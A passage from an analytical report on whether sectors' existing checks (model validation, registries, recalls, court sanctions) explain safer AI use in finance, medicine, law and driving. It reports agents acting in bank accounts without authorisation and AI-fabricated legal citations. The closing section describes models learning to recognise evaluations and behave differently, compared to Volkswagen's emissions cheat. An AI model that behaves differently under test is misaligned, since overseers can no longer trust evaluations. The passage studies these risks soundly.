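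When the market opened, the eighth server began running the old function, which kept sending orders because it did not register when a customer's order had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks and ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6.6 billion. Trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers started running the old function too.

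Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit within a second. But the limit was connected only to a monitoring screen, which relied on people to notice a problem and could not block orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

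In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the market-access rule. Anyone who had read only the rulebook in July 2012 would have assumed that the firm had the required controls. To check, someone would have had to send a test order above the limit and see whether the system rejected it. The correction premise therefore needs this kind of evidence, because a written limit that nobody has tried to break is weak evidence that the control works.

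### SR 11-7 and SR 26-2

The 2008 financial crisis strongly influenced how banks control their models. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a severe downturn, and too few independent people challenged those models, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a column in the trade paper American Banker. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

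Under SR 11-7, validators judged whether a model's design made sense, monitored the model in use, and compared its outputs with actual outcomes, including by backtesting. The regulators also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but the American Banker column notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule.

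The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out in full.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and risks call for |
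| Bank does not follow it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Much of the old method still applies. Banks should still generally validate a model before its first use, compare its results with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, with limits or closer monitoring. Regulators can still act against a bank if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

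A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should guide how it controls these systems. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so it applies when a bank scores loan applications with an ordinary machine-learning model, but not when a language model reads the same applications and recommends the same decisions. A wrong decision would harm the borrower just as much in either case.

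### Misfit or postponement

Soon afterwards, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies like AI may need a different approach. The American Banker column partly supports this view. According to the column, SR 11-7 was written for deterministic statistical models, and applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment.

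The technical argument for this view is fairly strong. SR 26-2 defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a 4% chance of default. A language model may instead write a letter to a customer, and two good letters can differ in every sentence. It may also answer the same question differently the next day, or change when its supplier updates it. When several agents work together, each acts on what the others produce, so a validator who approves them one at a time can miss an error that grows as it passes between them.

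But whether existing controls fit depends on the task as much as on the technology. If an agent approves a loan, the borrower will repay or default, so a bank can backtest the agent's decisions as it would a scoring model's. The exclusion covers such decisions as well as the letters, so it is broader than the technical argument justifies.

There is also good evidence for postponement. When the OCC announced the new guidance, it said the agencies planned to ask "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Five years earlier, the agencies had already asked banks how they governed and controlled AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). The U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put similar questions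 to the whole financial sector. In July 2026, a consultancy's briefing, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the new request as planned, and the agencies do not seem to have issued it by early December.

Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. If that is why they are waiting, the reason will probably still apply next year, so the delay has no natural end. Banks will keep deploying the systems in the meantime.

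### What regulators have done since

Examiners continued to ask about AI, and by June they were raising it in routine bank examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the year (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

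By October the questions had become more specific. Three of the top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). European supervisors, including the Bank of England, were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious failure or attack.

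The fullest official answer so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework the agency gave its examiners on 4 November. The title is the US government's new term for AI and does not imply that the systems are smarter than people. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however advanced the technology is. Its example is a simple agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This is a better dividing line than the one in the April footnote because it depends on the possible harm.

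Under the framework, much of the old method seems usable with changes, which weakens the claim that it does not fit. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may find some model-risk principles instructive, but banks may adapt their checks for systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. Banks may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. In speech recognition, word error rate failed to capture such rare, harmful errors.

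Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more hopeful, arguing that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. But those tools are useful only if examiners can insist on changes. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to formally criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct AI oversight.

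### What banks do meanwhile

Bowman says banks are relying on their existing risk-management frameworks. According to the American Banker column, most institutions have an AI governance committee, a list of approved tools and a policy against using any others. These measures are necessary but insufficient, in the column's view, because a policy is only an instruction unless the bank can prove that staff follow it. Knight's $2 million limit had the same weakness.

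The column suggests practical tests, such as whether the bank can list every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work computers, and whether it can name the person responsible for each agent in an important process. It also cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had mature arrangements for governing them. That survey covers companies in general, and banks may be better prepared because examiners have been questioning them about models since 2011.

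### How much AI finance uses, and how often it fails

Finance has used AI for decades. In a speech, Fed governor Michael Barr noted that another Fed governor had described its use in consumer lending in 1997 (Barr, 2025). By December 2025, banks of all sizes were exploring AI, and some were using sophisticated models to inform lending decisions and detect fraud in real time, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025).

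When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 75% were already using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the 2% figure is probably out of date.

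Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (November 2026) reported that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed had named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The survey measured concern about AI, not use of it. Some contacts were worried about cyberattacks, but others were thinking of the debts behind the AI boom or a fall in share prices, neither of which would involve a faulty model at a bank.

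Publicly reported incidents are few and often originate outside the bank. Anand and colleagues report that the security company CrowdStrike linked a hack on South Korean banks to someone who had probably used two AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. In the same November speech, Barr said that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Banks can't prevent this by validating their own models, because the agents belong to customers or thieves. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework does at least mention outside agents.

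Nobody appears to have published a comparison of failure rates between validated and unvalidated AI systems in finance. The two studies of recalled medical devices had problems, but the researchers could start from public lists of devices and recalls. Finance has no public list of the models banks use or of those models' failures. Large US banks report their operational losses to the Fed for its stress tests, but each bank's figures are confidential.

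Even with the data, comparing the failure rates of validated and unvalidated models could mislead, because banks check their most dangerous models most carefully. Suppose a bank fully validates 100 models that make large decisions, and 10 of them cause a loss. It does not validate 900 minor models, and 9 of those cause a loss. The validated models have a failure rate of 10% and the others 1%, even if validation prevented dozens of further losses. Researchers would need to compare similar models, doing similar amounts of work, at banks with different validation practices. Until someone does, the argument that validation makes AI in finance safer depends on reasoning and on accidents like Knight's, where nobody had tested the control that mattered.

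### When every firm's model passes

Even excellent validation at every bank could miss the largest losses. Suppose ten banks each have a model that fails on 1% of days, and their failures are unrelated. Three or more would then fail on the same day only about once in 35 years. If all ten instead used the same supplier's model, and it also failed on 1% of days, they would all fail together two or three times a year. Each bank's backtest would look the same in both cases, since each would see two or three bad days a year.

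Funds that use similar models can also make one another's models inaccurate by trading at the same time. For example, ten funds might each use a model that sells $200 million of a bond when its price falls by 2%. If one fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.4%, the market can absorb it. If all ten sell together, the price might fall by a further 4%, which could prompt other investors to sell as well. A backtest on past prices would not reveal this danger if few funds used such a model at the time.

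In August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily in the same few days, even though the market as a whole had no comparable losses. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold in a hurry, pushing down the prices of shares that the others also held. The funds held similar shares because they had independently found similar patterns in much the same data.

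Barr fears that AI could make such episodes more common. In a 2025 speech, Barr warned that agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies (Bloomberg Law, *Fed’s Barr Says AI’s Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale*, 2025). According to EconoTimes, Barr's concern in the November speech was that traders might depend on a few models trained on overlapping data, so that one flaw or one set of manipulated inputs could affect them all. This is still a forecast, since Barr added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

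The regulators' documents do little about this risk. In SR 26-2, the agencies recommend that a bank look at its models together as well as separately, and consider whether they share data or assumptions, but a bank can do this only for its own models. The OCC's framework does not imply that banks must add up their AI risks. Only someone with information from many firms could notice that they depend on the same model. Since January 2025, the European Union has required financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers for supervisors to inspect. These registers can reveal that firms share a vendor, but not that their separately built models have learned to make the same trade.

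Trading halts are the main existing control that does not depend on knowing which models firms share. They cover shares and some futures, but not the other places where agents might act together. Barr gives the example of bank deposits, where an agent could detect signs of trouble at a bank, or a slightly better interest rate elsewhere, and move its owner's money at once. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023 without such agents. An exchange can pause trading in a falling share for five minutes with little harm, but a bank that stopped withdrawals for five minutes would give its customers another reason to take their money out.

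## Whether sectors can be compared, and what explains their differences

Detection bias makes it hard to test the attribution premise, that verification infrastructure explains why AI is safer in some sectors than in others. The same infrastructure also finds failures, so a sector with good checks may record more of them than a sector with bad ones. Similarly, if banks published every failure of their AI systems, finance would look more dangerous even though nothing inside the banks had changed.

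### What a failure count measures

Suppose AI systems cause 100 failures a year in hospitals and 200 in consultancies. If the hospitals detect 80% of their failures and the consultancies detect 20%, the hospitals record 80 and the consultancies 40. If both use AI equally often, the failure rate is twice as high in the consultancies, but anyone comparing the records would conclude that it is twice as high in the hospitals.

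Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. If the consultancies adopted the hospitals' checks and so cut their failures from 200 to 100, the number of failures they recorded would still rise from 40 to 80. Anyone who looked only at the records would think the new checks had made things worse.

Dividing the number of recorded failures by the share of failures that get recorded would correct the bias, if that share were known. One way to estimate it is to compare two separate lists. Suppose a hospital's reviewers find 60 failures, patients report 50, and 30 are on both lists. Patients reported half of the reviewers' 60 cases, so they probably reported about half of all failures, which makes the total about 100. If both lists tend to include the same obvious errors, the true total is higher. Driving has police reports and insurance claims to compare, but many sectors have one list or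 none.

### Recorded software flaws in 2026

Detection of software security flaws improved very quickly in 2026. Security researchers list publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue and give each one an identifier, called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the new entries.

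The number of recorded software flaws doubled in a year, but software did not become twice as faulty. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Some of the growth is also administrative, because more organisations are now allowed to issue identifiers for flaws, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws.

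VulnCheck says that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, from about 670 to about 1,400. Other counts show a smaller rise. Talos found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% while published flaws rose by 105%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about two thirds higher than for 2025.

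Harm and detection therefore both increased, and the total number of recorded flaws cannot show how much each contributed to the increase. Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because letting more organizations issue identifiers raised only the number published.

Software flaws were also found faster than they were fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws in November and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Microsoft's monthly list of flaws grew from about 100 before June to 1,415 in October, of which attackers had exploited one. Security staff have to find that one among the rest, so better detection can slow down fixes.

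### Different stakes and easier tasks

Failure rates account for how much each sector uses AI, but they are hard to compare when one is per mile and another is per mammogram or medical note. Converting them to hours requires assumptions. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be about one crash every 60,000 hours. If each AI scribe draft at Davis covers a 20-minute visit, the 5.3% with a potentially serious error would be about one such draft every six hours. The scribe seems to fail more than 9,000 times as often, but the crashes hurt people, while doctors could correct the drafts before anyone relied on them.

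A fairer comparison is between each AI system and the people who did the same work before. Waymo's injury crash rate was 82% lower than that of human drivers, while the Swedish trial had 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But Waymo's cars were compared with drivers who may be tired, drunk or looking at a phone, and the Swedish software with two trained radiologists, so Waymo's larger improvement does not mean that roads have better checks than breast screening.

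Some tasks are also harder for AI, even when the checks are identical. In Ahuja's tests of document tasks from financial firms, one model scored 0.927 overall but only 0.319 on reconciling statements. It did about as well as chance at telling whether a statement reconciled, and it gave the right discrepancy even less often. The other three models scored between 0.917 and 0.986 on the same task. A firm's failure rate would therefore depend heavily on which model it used for which task.

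### Liability, regulation and simple uses first

The effects of liability and regulation are hard to separate from those of infrastructure, because banks and hospitals have plenty of all three. The two studies of recalled medical devices avoided some of this difficulty by comparing products under one regulator, but their estimates still depended on what the researchers adjusted for. A comparison of four sectors has far less data and at least five possible explanations for any difference, so almost any pattern would fit more than one of them.

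A sector can also keep its failure rate low by giving AI only simple work. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside a state rule so that a company can test AI under supervision. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, prescription refills were its first medical use because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state. The office has so far excluded controlled substances, emergencies and patients whose condition is unstable. It is less willing to test a use if a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

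Suppose AI makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 simple refills and 50 of every 1,000 complex cases. A state that allows only refills will have a harmful-error rate of 1 per 1,000. A state that allows equal numbers of both will have a rate of about 25 per 1,000, even if its checks are just as good. Starting with simple uses is sensible, but a sector with no registry or test procedure could also start with them.

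### Utah's prescribing pilots

Causation can also run the other way, with good performance leading to lighter checks. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a one-year pilot in Utah in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments to adults whose acne is not severe. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, of 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

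The details differ in the state's own description, where two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Weekly reviews follow, and later monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a case it has to hand over to a person. Pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and after a serious incident a physician must again review every prescription.

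This is a reasonable way to run a pilot, but it makes the benefit of checking hard to measure. Suppose a dependable tool makes one harmful error in 100 prescriptions and a poor tool makes ten. The state now checks only a sample of the dependable tool's prescriptions after the fact, so its one error reaches a patient. Physicians still review everything from the poor tool and stop eight of its ten errors, so two reach patients. A researcher who saw twice as much harm under full review as under sampling might wrongly conclude that review is useless, although it stopped eight errors.

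The evidence for moving to the next stage is also limited. In a separate pilot, Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, and a group of medicines can move to the second phase after 250 of its refills. If the software missed no hard stops in those 250 refills, its true rate of misses could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless miles. Agreement with physicians does not show that patients had good outcomes, and physicians who see the software's recommendation before they approve it may lean towards agreeing. Doctors also disagree with one another, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that they agreed with Doctronic about as often as with each other.

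In April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. State officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They added that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state has also tightened the requirement for Doctronic to advance, which was originally 250 refills in total, and removed two drugs from the list.

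### Fabricated citations in court

Courts are a good test of whether existing infrastructure is sufficient, because they have all five parts of it for legal citations. Published decisions are the reference standard, and anyone can look them up. Judgments form a public record, and judges can report lawyers to disciplinary bodies, strike out arguments and impose fines. Checking whether a case exists takes minutes, and the non-profit Free Law Project has free tools for it, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

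Courts still receive fabricated citations. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, a figure from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed cases involving AI-hallucinated or false citations. It reached 76 cases on 3 September (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 on 28 October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).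 In one, a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a nonexistent ruling generated by AI.

Checking citations is cheap, but someone who skips it shifts some of the cost to others. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs five minutes to check each of 20 citations, the check costs $500. If the lawyer skips it, the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff each have to do the work. If the lawyer's only risk is a $2,500 fine, skipping the check saves money on average unless the chance of a fine is above one in five. Lawyers can also lose clients or their licence, which should make most of them more careful. But most of the 2,000 decisions involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may not know how to look up a case.

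A quick check can also miss the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who submitted nonexistent quotations from real cases. A search for the case names would have found nothing wrong. When told of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalise his firm, which had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 of its staff.

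Existing infrastructure is therefore not sufficient, even where errors are among the easiest to check. The courts caught the errors in these cases, often before they affected the result, but catching one person's invented citation does little to stop the next person from filing another. The counts also don't show that AI is especially dangerous in law, because nobody knows how many filings people now write with AI. The 2,000 decisions could come from a tiny share of them.

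### Safe use without old checks

A safe deployment with little existing infrastructure would show that such infrastructure is not necessary. Everyday drafting is an easy example, because the user can read the result and a mistake usually does little harm. Among uses that could seriously hurt someone, Utah's refill pilot is one of the better candidates. Medicine has plenty of infrastructure, but refills have no obvious equivalent of a cancer registry to reveal mistakes later. Utah designed the staged reviews, agreement targets and monthly reports for the pilots.

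After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the software and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. But a licensed practitioner had approved every request, so these findings are little evidence of how safe the software would be on its own. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

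The pilots also rely on much older arrangements. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, pharmacists can question it, and the company must have malpractice insurance or cover the risk itself. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). New checks can apparently replace a missing registry, at least for simple tasks under close supervision. But a sector without licences, insurers or professional boards would have much more to build than Utah did.

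### What incident databases can show

Databases of AI incidents are most useful for learning how systems fail. In one of the English court cases, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could. Someone designing a test for legal AI might have thought to check for invented cases, but probably wouldn't have anticipated a request like this.

Public records of AI failures are much less useful for comparing sectors. Charlotin's database covers legal decisions (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), so it omits false citations that no judge mentions. Courts publish many of their decisions, while consultancies rarely publish the bad advice they gave. A researcher comparing the two from these records would find thousands of failures in law and very few in consulting. Even a rise in recorded failures within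 one sector is ambiguous, because judges who have read about fake citations will look for them more carefully.

The databases can also get the cause wrong. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted checking too little but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not establish where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 documented AI incidents and listed generative AI as the system involved. People can also use AI without realising it. A senior English prosecutor cited a fictitious precedent that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

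### Scoring verification directly

Instead of counting failures, researchers could score how well a sector can check AI and then see whether a high score predicts safe use. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 AI conference, proposes such a score, called Verification Coverage. It has six components, and each counts as 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not:

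- Domain coverage: people use the system only for the purpose it was approved for.
- Verifier strength: somebody can check the outputs.
- Monitoring maturity: somebody looks for failures after release.
- Accountability clarity: a named person or organisation is responsible.
- Contestability: people affected by a decision can get reasons and appeal.
- Revocation readiness: there are rules, fixed in advance, for withdrawing the system.

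The overall score is the lowest of the six component scores, so one missing component is enough to withhold approval. An average is less strict and can hide a dangerous gap, such as Knight Capital's trading limit, which could not block orders.

The paper applies the six components to five areas, rating each high, medium or low.

| Area | Components rated high | Components rated low |
|---|---|---|
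| Medicine | Domain, verifier, accountability | Monitoring |
| Credit | Domain, accountability, contestability | Monitoring |
| Employment | Domain | Revocation |
| Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure | Monitoring | Contestability |
| Criminal justice | Accountability | Verifier, monitoring, contestability, revocation |

Every sector has at least one low rating, so the lowest-component rule gives all five the same score. The rule may still be useful for deciding whether to approve a particular system, but it cannot predict which of these sectors will use AI more safely. Counting the high ratings instead ranks credit above autonomous systems, even though driverless taxis have much better public evidence of a low failure rate. Autonomous systems lose marks because pedestrians have no good way to appeal, but appeals matter for fairness and would not prevent a crash.

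Medicine's low rating for monitoring rests on firmer evidence. The paper cites a 2024 review that found a prospective study of performance after sale for only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices (9%). The other ratings are mostly judgements about laws and common practice, and the paper describes the table as "not an empirical measurement". There is also no standard scale for such ratings. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) points out that AI verification still lacks a shared ranking of evidence like the one medicine uses for different kinds of study.

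Verification Coverage also includes checks created for AI, such as the federal crash-reporting order. So even if a high score predicted safe use, it would not show that a sector needed to have checks in place before AI arrived.

### The four sectors side by side

A comparison limited to checks that predate today's AI looks like this:

| | Speech recognition | Breast screening | Driving | Finance |
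|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Human transcript | Biopsy or later diagnosis | Partial: crashes and traffic law | Defaults, losses and prices |
| Test procedure | Public tests since 1987 | Trials and old scans | For cars and drivers, not software | Validation and backtesting |
| Outcome record | None | Cancer registries | Police reports and insurance claims | Loan files and audit trails, mostly private |
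| Incident reporting | None | Device faults and some missed cancers | Incomplete reports to police | Mostly confidential |
| Power to stop | None specific | Device recalls | Vehicle recalls | Trading halts and regulators' orders |
| Public failure rate for AI | Word errors, not harm | Missed cancers, in trials | Crashes per mile, for Waymo | None |

Finance has one of the fullest sets of checks but no public failure rate for AI, so it cannot be used to support or refute the attribution premise. Speech recognition has the fewest checks, and its best-known measure does not count harm. That leaves breast screening and driving, where different things are measured.

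Organisations in the same sector can also behave very differently, as Waymo and Cruise did in San Francisco. Similarly, some hospitals tested Epic's sepsis tool and others did not. A sector's infrastructure cannot explain these differences, because the organisations share it.

### A study that could settle the question

A good study would change only the checking. Researchers could recruit 40 clinics that use the same AI scribe and randomly choose 20 to start auditing a sample of notes against recordings. Those clinics would tell doctors what the audits found and stop using the scribe for any type of visit where it made too many harmful errors. The other 20 would carry on as usual. A separate team would count the harmful errors in randomly chosen signed notes from all 40 clinics, before and after the change, without knowing which clinics had started audits. The team would check notes from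 every clinic equally closely, so the clinics with audits would not appear to have more errors just because they were looking for them.

Suppose the team found these rates:

| | Harmful errors per 1,000 notes before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics that started audits | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| Clinics that did not | 20 | 15 | −5 |

The audits prevented about 7 errors per 1,000 notes. Errors fell by 12 per 1,000 in the audited clinics, but they also fell by 5 in the other clinics, perhaps because doctors got used to the scribe. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 12 to the audits.

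To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the team would need to check about 40,000 notes, with 10,000 from each group before the change and 10,000 from each group afterwards. It would need more if the clinics differed greatly from one another. If all the error rates were a tenth as high, it would need about 400,000. *The Verification Tax* (2026), a paper on the statistics of auditing AI, gives a similar warning. In its example, auditors would need 1.25 million labelled cases to check whether a medical-imaging model's stated confidence is reliable for ten groups of patients, but only about 700,000 exist.

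The same paper estimates that an audit's results go out of date within months for medical AI and within hours for trading systems. The clinics would therefore have to use one version of the scribe throughout, or record which version produced each note.

A trial in clinics would show whether checking prevents failures there. To learn whether checking explains differences between sectors, researchers would need to repeat the trial in another sector, for example with AI agents that handle customers' complaints at banks. If better checking cut failures by a similar proportion in both places, infrastructure would be a more plausible explanation for differences between sectors. If it halved failures in clinics but barely changed them in banks, staff, incentives or the tasks themselves would probably matter more. To test whether having checks already in place helps, the trial would need to include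 some organisations with outcome records from before they used AI and others that had to start from scratch.

Utah could run a cheaper version now. Because Doctronic's medicines advance one group at a time, the state could compare groups that have moved to lighter review with those still under full review. It would have to choose at random which eligible group advances first, since the most commonly refilled medicines will otherwise reach 250 refills soonest. It would also need independent physicians to review the same share of refills in every group. Otherwise, a group under lighter review would seem safer just because fewer of its errors would be found.

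## Whether existing checks keep working as AI becomes more capable

A trial of note audits would show whether checking works on the AI scribes that clinics use now, but the premise that checks will keep working is about later systems, which will be more capable and more general. The best results so far come from narrow tools such as the Swedish mammogram software. General models and the agents built on them are harder to test because people give them open-ended tasks, they take long sequences of actions, and they may behave differently when they detect a test.

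### Open-ended tasks

Suppose a bank uses one model for 20 kinds of task, such as drafting letters, reconciling statements and recommending loans. If the model serves 10 kinds of customer and can use any of five tools, there are 1,000 combinations of task, customer and tool. The bank would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that one combination fails less than 1% of the time, by the arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless miles. Testing every combination would take 300,000 runs, and somebody would have to score each one. The bank could test only a few combinations and assume that the rest are similar, but that assumption could be wrong. One of Ahuja's models scored well overall but reconciled statements badly.

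The bank could also limit the model to ten permitted combinations, so that 3,000 runs would be enough. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends recording such limits with every test result, including the version, the permitted and excluded uses, the connected tools, and which decisions people keep. In the paper's example, a model screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may need an outside evaluation. Existing checks can work well within such limits, but the bank gives up much of the flexibility that made a general model attractive.

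### Long chains of action

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that buys supplies for a company. It finds suppliers, compares them, asks about changes to the product, negotiates, pays and confirms delivery. If each of these six steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Ding and Wang are mainly concerned with errors in the agent's surroundings, such as an out-of-date stock list, but the same arithmetic applies to the agent's own mistakes. Even with a 99% success rate per step, an agent has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

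The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never retries. If a check catches nine out of ten failed steps and the agent retries each of those once, the chance of completing the purchase correctly rises from 53% to 89%. Older infrastructure already provides some of these checks. A bank confirms that a payment went through and a warehouse records a delivery, but no similar check shows whether the agent negotiated a fair price.

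Ding and Wang conclude that commerce is an especially good place to develop agents, because other parties can confirm payments, deliveries and stock. They work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, and they have proposed but not yet run the experiments that could prove them wrong.

Long tasks also make it harder to find the cause of a failure, since a mistake in the third step may do no visible harm until the ninetieth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, distinguishes three kinds of oversight in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A sector that keeps detailed logs, as stock exchanges do, already has some of the records it would need to investigate incidents.

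### Behaviour under test

Some products behaved differently under test before modern AI. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

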